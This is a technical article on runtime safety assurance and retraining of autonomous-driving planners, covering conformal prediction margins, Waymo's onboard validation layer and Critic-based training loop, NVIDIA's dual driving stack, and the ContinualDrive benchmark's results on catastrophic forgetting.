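The guarantee is weaker because it concerns an average over time. Suppose a car with the Pittsburgh margin of 0.15 metres starts driving on streets that need the Singapore margin of 2.70 metres. Each failure widens the margin by 9.5 centimetres, so reaching 2.70 metres takes at least 27 failures, which could come one after another. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) warns that a series of severe violations can make a system diverge faster than the method adapts. Its own method therefore accounts for the cost of each violation, but it still limits only the long-run average cost. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution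 shift* (2025) aims to restore the target rate sooner after a shift, which shortens the period of frequent failures but does not rule it out.

Feedback also arrives late, and *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) includes this delay in its description of the method. The software cannot fully check a four-second certificate until four seconds have passed, and a planner that decides ten times a second makes 40 more decisions in that time. Some methods recalibrate only after they detect a change. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), these methods do not enforce the long-run average on every possible sequence of data.

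Robust conformal prediction widens the margin in advance so that its guarantee covers all conditions within a stated distance of the calibration data. For the turning vehicles, Long and colleagues allowed for shifts of up to 5 metres in most errors and arbitrary changes in another 5 per cent of cases. This restored coverage to between 90 and 97 per cent, depending on the version, but increased the margin from 20 metres to between 30 and 37. The developer must choose these allowances, and the guarantee no longer applies if the real change is larger.

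*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the allowance small by measuring a condition such as traffic density and generating synthetic calibration data to match it. Its guarantee is a probability of safety for each run instead of an average over time. The guarantee holds only if real traffic stays within the assumed distance of the synthetic traffic, and the method was tested only in simulation.

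### Recalibrating after an update

When a developer retrains a planner, both versions are available for comparison. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe old policy to limit a new one, by means of the identity

E_new[ℓ] = E_old[(π_new/π_old) ℓ],

where ℓ is the loss from an action and π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the two policies assign to it. If the new policy takes an action three times as often as the old one, each old record of that action counts three times. The method caps this ratio and searches for the highest cap that keeps the estimated loss within a chosen limit. It guarantees the expected loss of the capped policy, provided that the old policy is safe and the environment does not change. Prinster and colleagues tested it on tasks such as medical question answering and the design of biological molecules. Driving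 would be harder, because many planners output one trajectory without a probability, and because a planner's choices affect which situations it meets next.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, account for the way other people react to the new policy. After each round of driving they recalibrate, then add a term for the coming change:

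r_next = q + β‖π_next − π_now‖.

Here q is the newly calibrated margin, the double bars measure the largest change in the car's controls, and β limits how far other people's paths can shift in response. Since the next policy itself depends on r_next, they also derive a version that needs only the two margins. If the new margin is no larger than the current one, r_now, then

r_next = (q + κ r_now)/(1 + κ),

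where κ combines β with how strongly the policy responds to the margin. With a current margin of 2.0 metres, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, the next margin is 1.2 metres. The margin can therefore shrink only gradually, even if the new data would support a smaller one.

They simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. With their method, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region at the target rate of 90 per cent. A margin of about 0.54 metres, calibrated only once, almost never covered the pedestrian's path. Recalibrating without the extra term also failed in the early rounds but recovered later. In a second simulation, with quadcopters trained to avoid collisions, no collisions occurred with any of the methods.

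The guarantee applies to every round, with a stated confidence that the calibration data were not misleading. But it requires a known limit on how strongly people react, and there may be no useful limit for a pedestrian who either stops or steps out. The policies in these simulations also changed only through the margin, whereas retraining can change a network's behaviour in many ways at once. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process converges. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this convergence from coverage after each update, which a developer needs if they release every update.

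For a certificate like Chang and Ahmed's, the simplest recalibration is to run the updated planner on recorded sessions and compute a new margin. This accounts for the trajectories the updated planner chooses but not for the new states it reaches, because each recorded case starts where an earlier driver had taken the car. To cover those states, the developer needs sessions driven by the updated planner, in simulation or with a safety driver. The developer must keep calibration sessions out of the retraining data, since the planner may do unusually well on scenes it has trained on. If the developer computes margins for ten candidate updates and releases the one with the smallest, that margin is small partly by chance, so it needs to be recomputed on new sessions.

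## Waymo's onboard validation layer and retraining loop

A developer with a large driverless fleet can quickly collect new driving data after each update. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said the company had about 3,000 robotaxis that drove more than 4 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel. Waymo retrains its planner on this driving, and separate software in each car checks the planner's trajectories. The company has described both mainly in two blog posts, from December 2025 and August 2026. The posts cover the general design but include no error rates for the checks.

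### From foundation model to onboard planner

Waymo's software starts from a foundation model, a large network that is trained once and then adapted to several tasks. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, Waymo's December 2025 post, describes two encoders that process sensor data. One combines camera, lidar and radar data quickly enough for immediate reactions. The other, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, handles rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A system that checked only for collisions and traffic violations might let the car drive past the fire. A decoder uses the output of both encoders to predict what other road users will do, draw a detailed map and generate the car's trajectory.

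The encoders and decoder exchange information in two forms, embeddings and structured outputs. Embeddings are lists of numbers whose meaning the network develops during training, and they can carry details that no engineer defined. Structured outputs describe things people can name, such as objects, their attributes and parts of the road. Dolgov said that the structured outputs make it possible to simulate traffic without generating images, to check trajectories in real time and to specify what counts as good driving. Waymo still trains the parts together, so training can use errors in the final trajectory to adjust weights throughout the system, including those in the encoders, which is why Dolgov also calls the system end-to-end.

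Waymo adapts the foundation model into three large "teacher" models. The Driver plans, the Simulator generates traffic, and the Critic judges driving. All three are too big for their everyday jobs, so Waymo distils each one into a smaller "student" trained to reproduce the teacher's output. Waymo has not published its training loss, but the simplest version for a planner is the imitation formula with the teacher's trajectory in place of the human's:

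(1/N) Σ L(π_teacher(oᵢ), π_student(oᵢ)).

A student with zero loss would repeat every mistake the teacher makes on the training data, and a real student adds some of its own. Waymo therefore can't rely on tests of the teacher alone and has to test the student that drives the car.

### How independent the validation layer is

Waymo said in December 2025 that a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies the Driver's trajectories. In August 2026 it described the layer as independent and AI-based, though one outside reader, bengravell, had taken it to be "presumably not learned". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning, and is supposed to stop any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

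This makes the layer different from SafetyNet's fixed rules, because a learned checker has its own error rate. If Waymo retrains the checker, it has to measure that error rate again. The layer may combine learned and fixed parts, for instance by predicting where a pedestrian will walk and then enforcing a minimum distance. The distance would then be a hard limit, but the prediction could still be wrong.

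The layer's independence also depends on its inputs. The December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the foundation model's decoder. The onboard software mirrors the foundation model's structure, so the planner in the car probably produces these signals too. If the signals describe objects and lanes, the layer assesses the trajectory itself but relies on the planner's perception. If they estimate how safe the trajectory is, the planner's network is partly assessing its own output. Waymo has not said which kind they are.

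Shared perception would affect some checks more than others. Checking a limit on curvature or acceleration requires only the trajectory and the car's physical properties, so it would still work if the cameras and lidar detected nothing. A red-light check needs the colour of the light, and a collision check needs the positions of other road users, so neither can catch a mistake caused by an error in the shared encoder.

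Even a small share of common failures can cancel most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 10,000 miles and that the checker misses one dangerous trajectory in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous trajectory gets through once every 10 million miles. Now suppose that 2 per cent of the dangerous trajectories come from perception errors that the checker shares, so that it misses all of those. The rate per mile becomes

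0.02/10,000 + (0.98/10,000) × (1/1,000) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁶,

or about once every 480,000 miles. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, this is the difference between one dangerous trajectory every two and a half weeks and about eight a week. Making the checker ten times better at everything else would only improve the figure to about once every 500,000 miles.

Even with separate inputs, the planner and checker could fail together if they were trained on similar data. If the data contain few cyclists who turn without signalling, both networks may predict that a cyclist will go straight. Reinforcement learning could also make them fail together, because a planner rewarded whenever its trajectory passes the checker will tend to find trajectories that the checker wrongly accepts. Waymo has not said whether the validation layer plays any part in training the Driver.

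Sharing perception between the planner and the checker also has an advantage. Dolgov described a robotaxi in San Francisco that was edging around a stopped bus when it detected a pedestrian hidden on the other side. Lidar pulses had passed under the bus and returned a faint, noisy reflection of the person's moving feet, from which the network detected the pedestrian and predicted their movement. The car slowed down and gave the bus more room. A simple, separate obstacle detector like the one in Perception Simplex would probably have missed this person. A checker that uses the best available perception catches more hazards, but it also misses those that the planner's perception misses. Waymo could run both kinds of check, although it has not said that it does.

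Dolgov also said that the cameras, lidar and radar each have their own encoder, and that the network combines the results into one estimate of the car's surroundings. The car does not form a separate estimate from each type of sensor and then compare them. Having three types of sensor makes it less likely that bad weather or darkness will hide something from the car, but it does not protect against an error in the network that combines their data.

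Waymo has also not published how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how many dangerous ones it misses, what the car does after a rejection, or whether the layer changes whenever the planner does. The company reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and by December 2025 they had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole is safe, but weak evidence about the layer, because a good planner that the layer rarely corrected could produce the same crash record as a worse one that it corrected often.

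### The inner and outer learning loops

Waymo's inner loop trains the Driver by reinforcement learning in simulation. The Driver acts, the Simulator's traffic responds, and the Critic's evaluation provides the reward. Dolgov said that imitating human drivers had proved insufficient and that the Driver also needed closed-loop training.

Many of these simulations can use objects and lanes directly, which takes much less computation than generating data for every sensor. Simulations run this way leave out perception errors, as SafetyNet's did. For tests that include perception, the Simulator can generate artificial sensor data. Waymo (2026) demonstrated this in *The Waymo World Model* with a scene in which the car avoids a wrong-way vehicle. The scene begins as a real event and continues with camera and lidar images from a generative model.

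In the outer loop, the Critic searches the fleet's driving logs for poor behaviour, and Waymo generates a better alternative for each event and adds it to the training data. After retraining, Waymo tests the new Driver in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Before the update reaches the road, Waymo must find no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. In its August 2026 account, Waymo added that reports from riders and local communities help to identify problems, and that automatic labelling software categorises the data.

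Suppose a robotaxi brakes late for a bus pulling out from a stop. The Critic flags the event, and the new training example shows the car slowing two seconds earlier. This correction process resembles DAgger, so it should help reduce compounding errors. But DAgger depends on a reliable expert, and Waymo has not explained how it generates the better behaviour or how often a person reviews it.

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. The new data contain situations that occur only when the car drives itself, such as other drivers' reactions to a robotaxi. They also contain patterns in the Driver's own behavior. If the Critic fails to flag a bad pattern and Waymo also trains on unflagged driving, retraining could reinforce that pattern.

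### When Driver, Simulator and Critic share a blind spot

Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Waymo's Critic is a separate model, but it and the Driver start from the same foundation model and may have inherited some of the same errors.

To see how this could distort the outer loop, suppose that the fleet makes 100 driving errors per million miles, that the Critic can detect 80 of them, and that each round of retraining removes three quarters of the errors the Critic detects.

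| Rounds of retraining | Errors the Critic recognises | Errors it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

After three rounds, the Critic would measure an improvement of nearly 99 per cent, while the true improvement would be 79 per cent. Further rounds could fix almost none of the remaining errors. In reality, retraining on one error may also fix similar ones that the Critic missed, or introduce new errors.

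The Simulator can hide errors in a different way. Dolgov explained that predicting what a pedestrian will do and generating a realistic simulated pedestrian require much the same understanding, so one foundation model can support both. If that model underestimated how often people step out from behind a stopped bus, the Driver would not plan for it, but simulated pedestrians would rarely do it, so the Driver would still pass the test. Gigaflow's self-play collision rates have a similar weakness.

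The three models share an origin, but Waymo trains them for different tasks, and the Critic has hindsight when it examines a log. If the car detected a pedestrian too late, the log shows the pedestrian clearly a second later, so the Critic can work out when the car should have braked. Hindsight helps much less with an object that the system never detected, or with a traffic rule that the Critic and the driving model have both learned wrongly.

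Waymo's stated safeguards are several complementary evaluation methods, expert human judgement and a governance process for deciding whether an update is ready. The most useful evidence of a blind spot the models share comes from outside them. A collision, rider complaint or police report can reveal a problem that the Critic classifies as normal driving. But rare problems may take many miles to produce such evidence, and Waymo has not published how often people find errors that the Critic missed.

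Waymo could estimate the rate of serious errors among drives that the Critic did not flag by having people review a random sample of them. Finding no serious errors in 3,000 independent drives would support a rate below one in a thousand, provided that the reviewers missed nothing. Even a large sample of flagged drives could not provide this estimate.

Updating the foundation model can change the Critic along with the Driver. If the new Critic flags the new Driver less often, the Driver may have improved, or the Critic may have become more lenient. Scoring the old and new Drivers with both versions of the Critic would help separate these explanations, but it would not reveal errors that both Critics miss.

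### The dispute over purely end-to-end driving

Waymo cites its structured outputs and validation layer when arguing against purely end-to-end systems, in which a network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that such systems had not met the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates. He argued that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car cannot undo a mistake. Axios named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that disagree.

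Waymo tried the alternative in a research project called EMMA, in which it trained a vision-language model to output trajectories. Dolgov said the model drove well in ordinary conditions but was orders of magnitude short of what driverless operation requires. He thought a similar design might be enough for a driver-assistance product, where a person can take over.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, set out the opposing case in a post on 25 October 2025, as Wallstreetcn reported in *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). As part of his argument, he called the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined", in a passage quoted by qwagrox in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. End-to-end training avoids having to define it. This argument is strong against a pipeline that passes only boxes and lanes to the planner, but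 much weaker against Waymo's design, which also passes embeddings and trains its parts together.

Elluswamy also argues that human values are easier to learn from data than to write down as rules. Teslarati reported his example of judging whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay put. This argument does apply to a validation layer. If a fallen branch blocks the lane, a sensible driver may cross a solid line to get round it, but a strict traffic-law check would reject that trajectory. A learned checker might handle the exception better, which could be one reason Waymo uses AI in its layer, but it can also learn to allow exceptions it shouldn't.

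Alex Kendall, chief executive of Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, made a related objection in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview. He said that combining a rules-based system with an end-to-end one can produce "the worst of both worlds" or simply add cost and complexity. SafetyNet's rules made the car hold back more often, as Kendall might expect, but they also prevented most simulated collisions. Its planner was an early network. A better one would leave fewer collisions for the rules to prevent, but false alarms could remain just as frequent.

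Critics have long told Kendall that end-to-end networks are impossible to interpret. He replied that researchers now have good tools for understanding them, and that it is naive to expect to trace a complex decision to a single line of code. He may well be right, but a validation layer only has to determine whether a trajectory is safe, not why the planner chose it. Kendall also accepted part of Waymo's argument, saying that developers cannot just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, and that the architecture itself has to be safe by design. He therefore disagrees with Waymo mainly about how to build in that safety, and the interview gives few details of Wayve's method.

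Waymo and Wayve also disagree about whether driver assistance leads naturally to driverless cars. Waymo calls that route a "false summit", and Dolgov described the step as a qualitative jump, though not an impossible one. Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* reports that Wayve considers the step fairly small. During Autocar's demonstration in London traffic, the safety driver did not touch the controls for nearly an hour, but an hour without an intervention is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about three interventions an hour. Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in a service that Futurum's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads* describes as supervised.

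Waymo has the strongest driverless record of these companies, with more than 200 million miles by August 2026. That record cannot show which architecture is safer, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and the company has had more than 15 years to develop them. A direct test would compare the same planner with and without a validation layer, but none of these public statements includes one. Axios also pointed out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo because of its head start.

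### NVIDIA's second driving stack

NVIDIA combines an end-to-end network with a complete conventional driving system, and its documents distinguish the two more clearly than Waymo's do. In 2025, NVIDIA quoted Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, as saying that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers cannot verify each part separately and then combine the results. Its DRIVE AV product page describes the conventional system as a safety-certified perception and planning stack. That system therefore has its own perception, which should reduce the risk that both systems miss the same pedestrian, although they may still share sensors or training data.

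Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, that both systems run at the same time and a "policy and safety evaluator" decides which one drives. The end-to-end model, called Alpamayo, drives when the evaluator has high confidence in it. Otherwise the car goes back to the conventional system, which NVIDIA spent six or seven years building so that engineers could trace its decisions. This is close to a Simplex switch, but Simplex switches based on whether the trusted controller can still recover, while Huang described a choice based on confidence. A network can be confident but wrong, so the conventional system may get control too late to stop the car.

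In June 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails in its Halos operating system as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, whereas Waymo's layer is AI-based. NVIDIA does not explain in these documents how the evaluator measures confidence or whether it is learned. The current version in the Mercedes-Benz CLA is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise, so its safety record will not be directly comparable with that of Waymo's robotaxis.

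Huang said that NVIDIA would keep updating the car with new versions of Alpamayo. The conventional system does not contain Alpamayo's weights, so evidence about how that system drives can remain valid after those updates. Evidence about the switch between the two systems is more easily invalidated. For example, the evaluator might use Alpamayo's own confidence and require at least 92 per cent. If the old version's confidence in a certain type of situation was 90 per cent and the new version's is 95, the new version will drive where the conventional system used to, even if it drives no better there than the old version.

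## ContinualDrive: two planners retrained on new driving logs

ContinualDrive, a November 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, retrains two open-source planners under controlled conditions, which outsiders cannot do with Waymo's planner. It treats both planners as if they were already in service, trains each on seven batches of driving data in turn, and compares the results with the starting version, called the deployed checkpoint. The batches stand in for a stream of new fleet data. They contain human driving from the nuPlan logs, sorted by type of scene, and none of it came from a fleet running either planner.

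### How a network forgets

Catastrophic forgetting happens because training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current data, and the same weights also determine what the network does everywhere else. A planner with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose that it chooses its headway, in seconds, as

h = w₁ + w₂r,

where r is 1 in rain and 0 on a dry road. The deployed version has w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, so it always keeps two seconds, which is right for dry roads. The new data come only from rainy days, when human drivers keep four seconds. Both weights contribute equally when r = 1, so gradient descent raises each of them by 1. The planner now keeps four seconds in the rain, but it also keeps three seconds on dry roads. Setting w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 2 would have been right in both conditions, but nothing in the rainy data favours that solution over the other.

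### Two planners and seven groups

PlanTF is a transformer with about 2 million weights that learns by imitating human drivers. According to *CarPLAN* (2026), it receives the car's present state but not its past motion, and training randomly hides parts of that state to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Diffusion Planner, by Zheng and colleagues, has about 6 million weights and generates the car's trajectory together with predictions for neighbouring vehicles.

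Li and colleagues used the published weights for Diffusion Planner but trained the starting version of PlanTF themselves, on 300,000 samples from three of the scene groups. In closed loop, their PlanTF scored 0.528 out of 1 and Diffusion Planner 0.823. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which introduced PlanTF, reports about 0.86 on randomly chosen nuPlan scenarios and 0.73 on hard ones. The scenarios differ, but ContinualDrive's PlanTF is probably weaker than the original.

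The groups take their names from nuPlan's scenario labels, which often describe them badly:

| Group, in forward order | Training samples | What the samples contain |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through traffic lights | 100,000 | Junction crossings with and without lights |
| Following a vehicle | 58,199 | 93% following a lane with no vehicle ahead |
| High sideways acceleration | 11,282 | 99% as labelled |
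| Near several vehicles | 38,146 | 74% as labelled, 23% near a fast vehicle |
| Waiting for pedestrians | 72,811 | 4% as labelled |
| Pick-up and drop-off | 33,501 | Car parks only, though the tests mostly use pick-up and drop-off points |
| Stationary | 100,000 | 4% as labelled |

An eighth group, high-speed driving, served only for testing.

Each planner made 20 training passes through each group before moving on to the next. Li and colleagues tried four training methods on each planner and ran each method three times, twice in the table's order with different random seeds and once in reverse order, for a total of 24 core runs. The "main run" of a method is the first of its two runs in the table's order.

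### Four ways to retrain

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, as in the headway example.

The second method freezes the original network and inserts small trainable layers called adapters. An adapter receives a vector x from the layer before it and passes on

x + W_up g(W_down x).

W_down compresses the vector to 16 numbers, g is a fixed nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result to the original size. W_up starts at zero, so a new adapter leaves the planner's output unchanged. The eight adapters added to PlanTF have 32,768 weights in total, 1.6 per cent as many as the original network. Adapters limit how many weights can change, but they process every scene, so they can still change how the planner drives in all of them.

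Replay adds old examples to the adapter training. After finishing each group, the software stores 512 random samples from it. For every 64 new samples it then draws 16 stored ones and minimises

L_new + 0.25 L_old.

In the headway example, stored dry-road samples would move w₁ back to 2, so that w₂ accounts for the rain. *H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied a form of replay to networks that predict the paths of other road users and reduced forgetting by 23 per cent on average.

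Gradient projection stores directions instead of samples. A layer with weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx, so a change ΔW leaves the layer's output for an old input alone if ΔW x = 0. After each group, the software records the inputs that reach each adapter layer on up to 1,024 samples. It finds the main directions in which they vary, keeps up to 16 per layer as the columns of a matrix U, and from then on replaces each gradient G with

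G(I − UUᵀ),

which removes the part that acts on those directions. On dry roads, the inputs to the two headway weights are always (1, 0). Projection would therefore block any change to w₁, and training on rain would raise w₂ to 2.

In practice, some of the update still falls along the protected directions, because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each weight's projected gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. For example, if the protected direction is (1, 1), a projected gradient of (1, −1) has no component along it, but AdamW might rescale that gradient to (1, −0.5), which has one. In a run that Li and colleagues traced in detail, about 10 per cent of the update to the compressing layers fell within the protected directions.

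Replay and projection can protect only the groups the planner has already finished training on. Neither used data from the deployed checkpoint's original training, so they offered no protection during the first update.

### What retraining did to the scores

The main test was a set of 64 closed-loop simulations of 20 seconds each, eight from every group, which Li and colleagues ran with both replayed and reacting traffic. nuPlan scores each simulation as

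G × (5P + 5T + 4S + 2C)/16,

where P stands for progress, T for time to collision, S for keeping to the speed limit and C for comfort. The weights come from *CaRL* (2025). As in NAVSIM's score, an at-fault collision or a road departure makes G zero, according to *Mosaic* (2026). A car that does everything perfectly except for half marks on speed scores 0.875, and it scores 0 if it also clips a parked car in the last second. The average over many simulations therefore depends heavily on how many of them end in a violation.

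Li and colleagues also counted the simulations each planner passed. A planner passes if it causes no collision, stays within the drivable area, drives in the right direction and makes a minimum amount of progress.

These are the main-run results with replayed traffic, on the 56 simulations from the seven trained groups. "Lost" simulations are those that the deployed checkpoint passed and the final version failed:

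| Training method | PlanTF score | Lost / gained | Diffusion Planner score | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed checkpoint) | 0.528 | (32 of 56 pass) | 0.823 | (48 of 56 pass) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

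Full fine-tuning halved PlanTF's score. Diffusion Planner ended slightly above its starting score with replay and with projection, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the replay result ranges from a loss of 0.042 to a gain of 0.062. None of the 24 core runs produced a final version that measurably beat the deployed checkpoint in closed loop, on either the score or the pass rate, with either kind of traffic.

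That is partly because 56 simulations are too few to detect small changes reliably. They give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a typical change only if it is at least 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. To check, Li and colleagues tested the eight main-run planners on 720 scenarios, 630 of them from the trained groups. All eight scored below their deployed checkpoints. Diffusion Planner's score on this larger set fell from 0.851 to 0.820 with replay and to 0.829 with projection. These two losses are close to the limit of what even 630 scenarios can detect, and they are reported without confidence intervals. The larger set also includes the original 64 scenarios and draws the rest from the same pool. Still, its results make it unlikely that the smaller test missed an improvement.

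A set of 18 additional runs with LoRA came closest to being an exception. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA to it, where B and A are thin matrices. Four of these runs ended at or above the deployed checkpoint's score, but by at most 0.022, which is well within the noise of the 56 simulations.

Forgetting explains much of the damage. When Li and colleagues trained on all seven groups shuffled together, PlanTF scored 0.480 instead of 0.258 after full fine-tuning, and Diffusion Planner scored 0.822 instead of 0.318 with adapters. But even joint training did not raise either planner's score above its starting point, so forgetting cannot be the only problem. This may be because all this training imitates human drivers, while nuPlan's metrics favor cautious driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that a planner that merely avoids collisions and stays on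 the road may score better than one that imitates human driving.

Higher scores were possible. A planner in *CaRL*, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward modelled on nuPlan's score, reached about 0.94 with replayed traffic and 0.93 with reacting traffic. ContinualDrive did not test reinforcement learning updates of this kind.

### The damage from the "stationary" group

Most of Diffusion Planner's collapse came from training on the stationary group. After six groups, the closed-loop score of the version with adapters alone had fallen by only 0.038, too little to distinguish from no change. After training on the stationary group, the score fell by another 0.468. Its average open-loop error rose from 3.9 to 11.2 metres.

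The stationary group harmed the planner wherever it came in the sequence. In the reverse order, it came first and caused a similar collapse, but the next update undid 88 per cent of the damage, and the planner finished at 0.776. When Li and colleagues tried a third order, with the group fourth, the error jumped to 12.6 metres and fell to 3.7 after the next group, and the planner finished at 0.770. A developer who tested only the last version in either sequence would not have known that an earlier one was much worse.

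Replay and projection removed 97 to 99 per cent of this jump in error when the stationary group came last. They had no effect when it came first, because they had not stored anything yet. It is unclear how selective the protection was, since skipping the stationary group would have worked about as well. With replay or projection, the final Diffusion Planner drove about as well as the adapter version had before its last update, and neither method noticeably improved its predictions on the stationary group.

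In the main run, adapters did 1.75 times as much harm to the other groups as full fine-tuning, even though they changed less than 1 per cent as many weights.

Group size does not fully explain the effect. When every group had 10,000 samples, the stationary update still raised the error on the other groups by 3.9 metres, about seven times as much as any other update in that run. The error on stationary scenes also rose, from 1.1 to 1.7 metres, so the planner got worse on the other groups without improving on the new one.

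The training recipe may be partly to blame. Diffusion Planner's published weights are a running average of the weights during training,

θ_avg ← βθ_avg + (1 − β)θ,

with β slightly below 1, which smooths out the effect of the most recent batches. Li and colleagues trained and tested the unaveraged weights during their updates. They did not test whether averaging would have prevented the collapse. The other groups caused no comparable collapse without it, but the stationary group might be unusually sensitive.

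A smaller experiment supports the suspicion that something is wrong with the training recipe. When a wider set of adapters was trained on the first group alone, the loss used in training fell by 17 per cent on held-out scenes, but the planner's finished trajectories were 0.79 metres further from the human driver's than before. The same happened on scenes it had trained on, which rules out ordinary overfitting. The loss measures one denoising step at a time, so small changes that help each of the ten steps may together produce a worse trajectory. Closed-loop driving worsened much less, with the planner passing 557 of 640 scenarios from that group, compared with 571 before.

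### How much depends on the recipe

A developer would probably retrain more carefully than Li and colleagues did. They gave every group the same 20 passes and peak learning rate, and kept the last version without checking whether an earlier one was better. They also left out the data used to train the deployed checkpoint. A company normally still has its old training data and can mix it with the new, which amounts to replay from the first update onwards. The results are good evidence that retraining on new data alone can make a planner worse, but they don't show how often commercial updates do so.

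PlanTF's results also depend on its unusual starting point, a deployed checkpoint trained on only three kinds of scene. Training on the other groups should have helped it considerably, so its failure to improve is more surprising than Diffusion Planner's. But Li and colleagues warn that their handling of the network's normalisation layers may have contributed to the loss under full fine-tuning. With only two planners tested, it is hard to tell which problems are general.

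The data may matter as much as the retraining method. These logs don't contain the planner's own mistakes, which retraining on takeovers is meant to supply. Both planners also received object positions and maps as input, so the benchmark doesn't test for problems that arise when perception changes at the same time as the planner.

### Open-loop error and closed-loop driving

Many of these updates would have passed an open-loop test. PlanTF's open-loop error was lower than the deployed checkpoint's in 6 of its 12 core runs, but its closed-loop score and pass rate fell in all 12, with both kinds of traffic. In the main run with replay, the initial eight-second trajectories in the 56 scenarios moved an average of 1.5 metres closer to the human driver's, but the driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

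Part of the reason may be that the two tests depend on different parts of a trajectory. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) points out that nuPlan's closed-loop score depends mainly on short-term actions, while average error over eight seconds depends mostly on the later positions, where errors are largest. Suppose an update reduces a planner's error at eight seconds from 8 metres to 4, but increases its error at one second from 10 centimetres to 40. Its average error will probably fall, but it will steer worse.

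Closed-loop results can also improve while open-loop error gets worse. PlanTF with adapters was trained on the stationary group at the end of the main run, and its eight-second error on the other groups rose by 1.6 metres. Of those groups' 48 closed-loop simulations, it passed 13 that it had failed before and failed none that it had passed.

Open-loop error still flagged all four core runs in which Diffusion Planner collapsed, and it ranked the PlanTF runs in roughly the same order as closed-loop testing did. But it could not show whether a planner had become better than the one in service, so Li and colleagues recommend using open-loop tests to detect collapse and closed-loop tests to make that comparison.

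### A loss that the forgetting measure misses

Researchers often measure forgetting by backward transfer, which was introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). It compares a network's score on each task at the end of training with its score immediately after learning that task. If a planner scored 0.60 on a group before retraining, 0.45 just after training on it and 0.45 at the end, its backward transfer is zero. This counts as no forgetting, even though the planner scores 0.15 lower on that group than the version in service.

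Let Q(i, j) be the score, after i updates, on the group learned in update j, so that Q(0, j) is the deployed checkpoint's score. For seven groups, backward transfer is

BWT = (1/6) Σ [Q(7, j) − Q(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to 6.

The seventh group is missing because no later update can make the planner forget it. The change at the learning endpoint compares the planner just after each update with the deployed checkpoint:

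Δ_end = (1/7) Σ [Q(j, j) − Q(0, j)], summed over j = 1 to 7.

The final change, Δ_fin, is the average of Q(7, j) − Q(0, j) over all seven groups. Adding and subtracting Q(j, j) in each term gives

Δ_fin = Δ_end + (6/7) BWT.

For PlanTF's 12 core runs together, closed-loop scores with replayed traffic give

−0.130 + (6/7) × (−0.007) ≈ −0.136,

which Li and colleagues report as −0.135 because they rounded at the end. Nearly all of the loss was already there when the planner had just finished learning each group. Backward transfer was indistinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from −0.096 to 0.086, while the final change was clearly negative.

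In the main runs, the first update accounted for between 44 and 93 per cent of this loss at the learning endpoint, depending on the method. That update used junction scenes, which PlanTF had already trained on before deployment. A comparison that started from the first retrained version would have missed this early loss.

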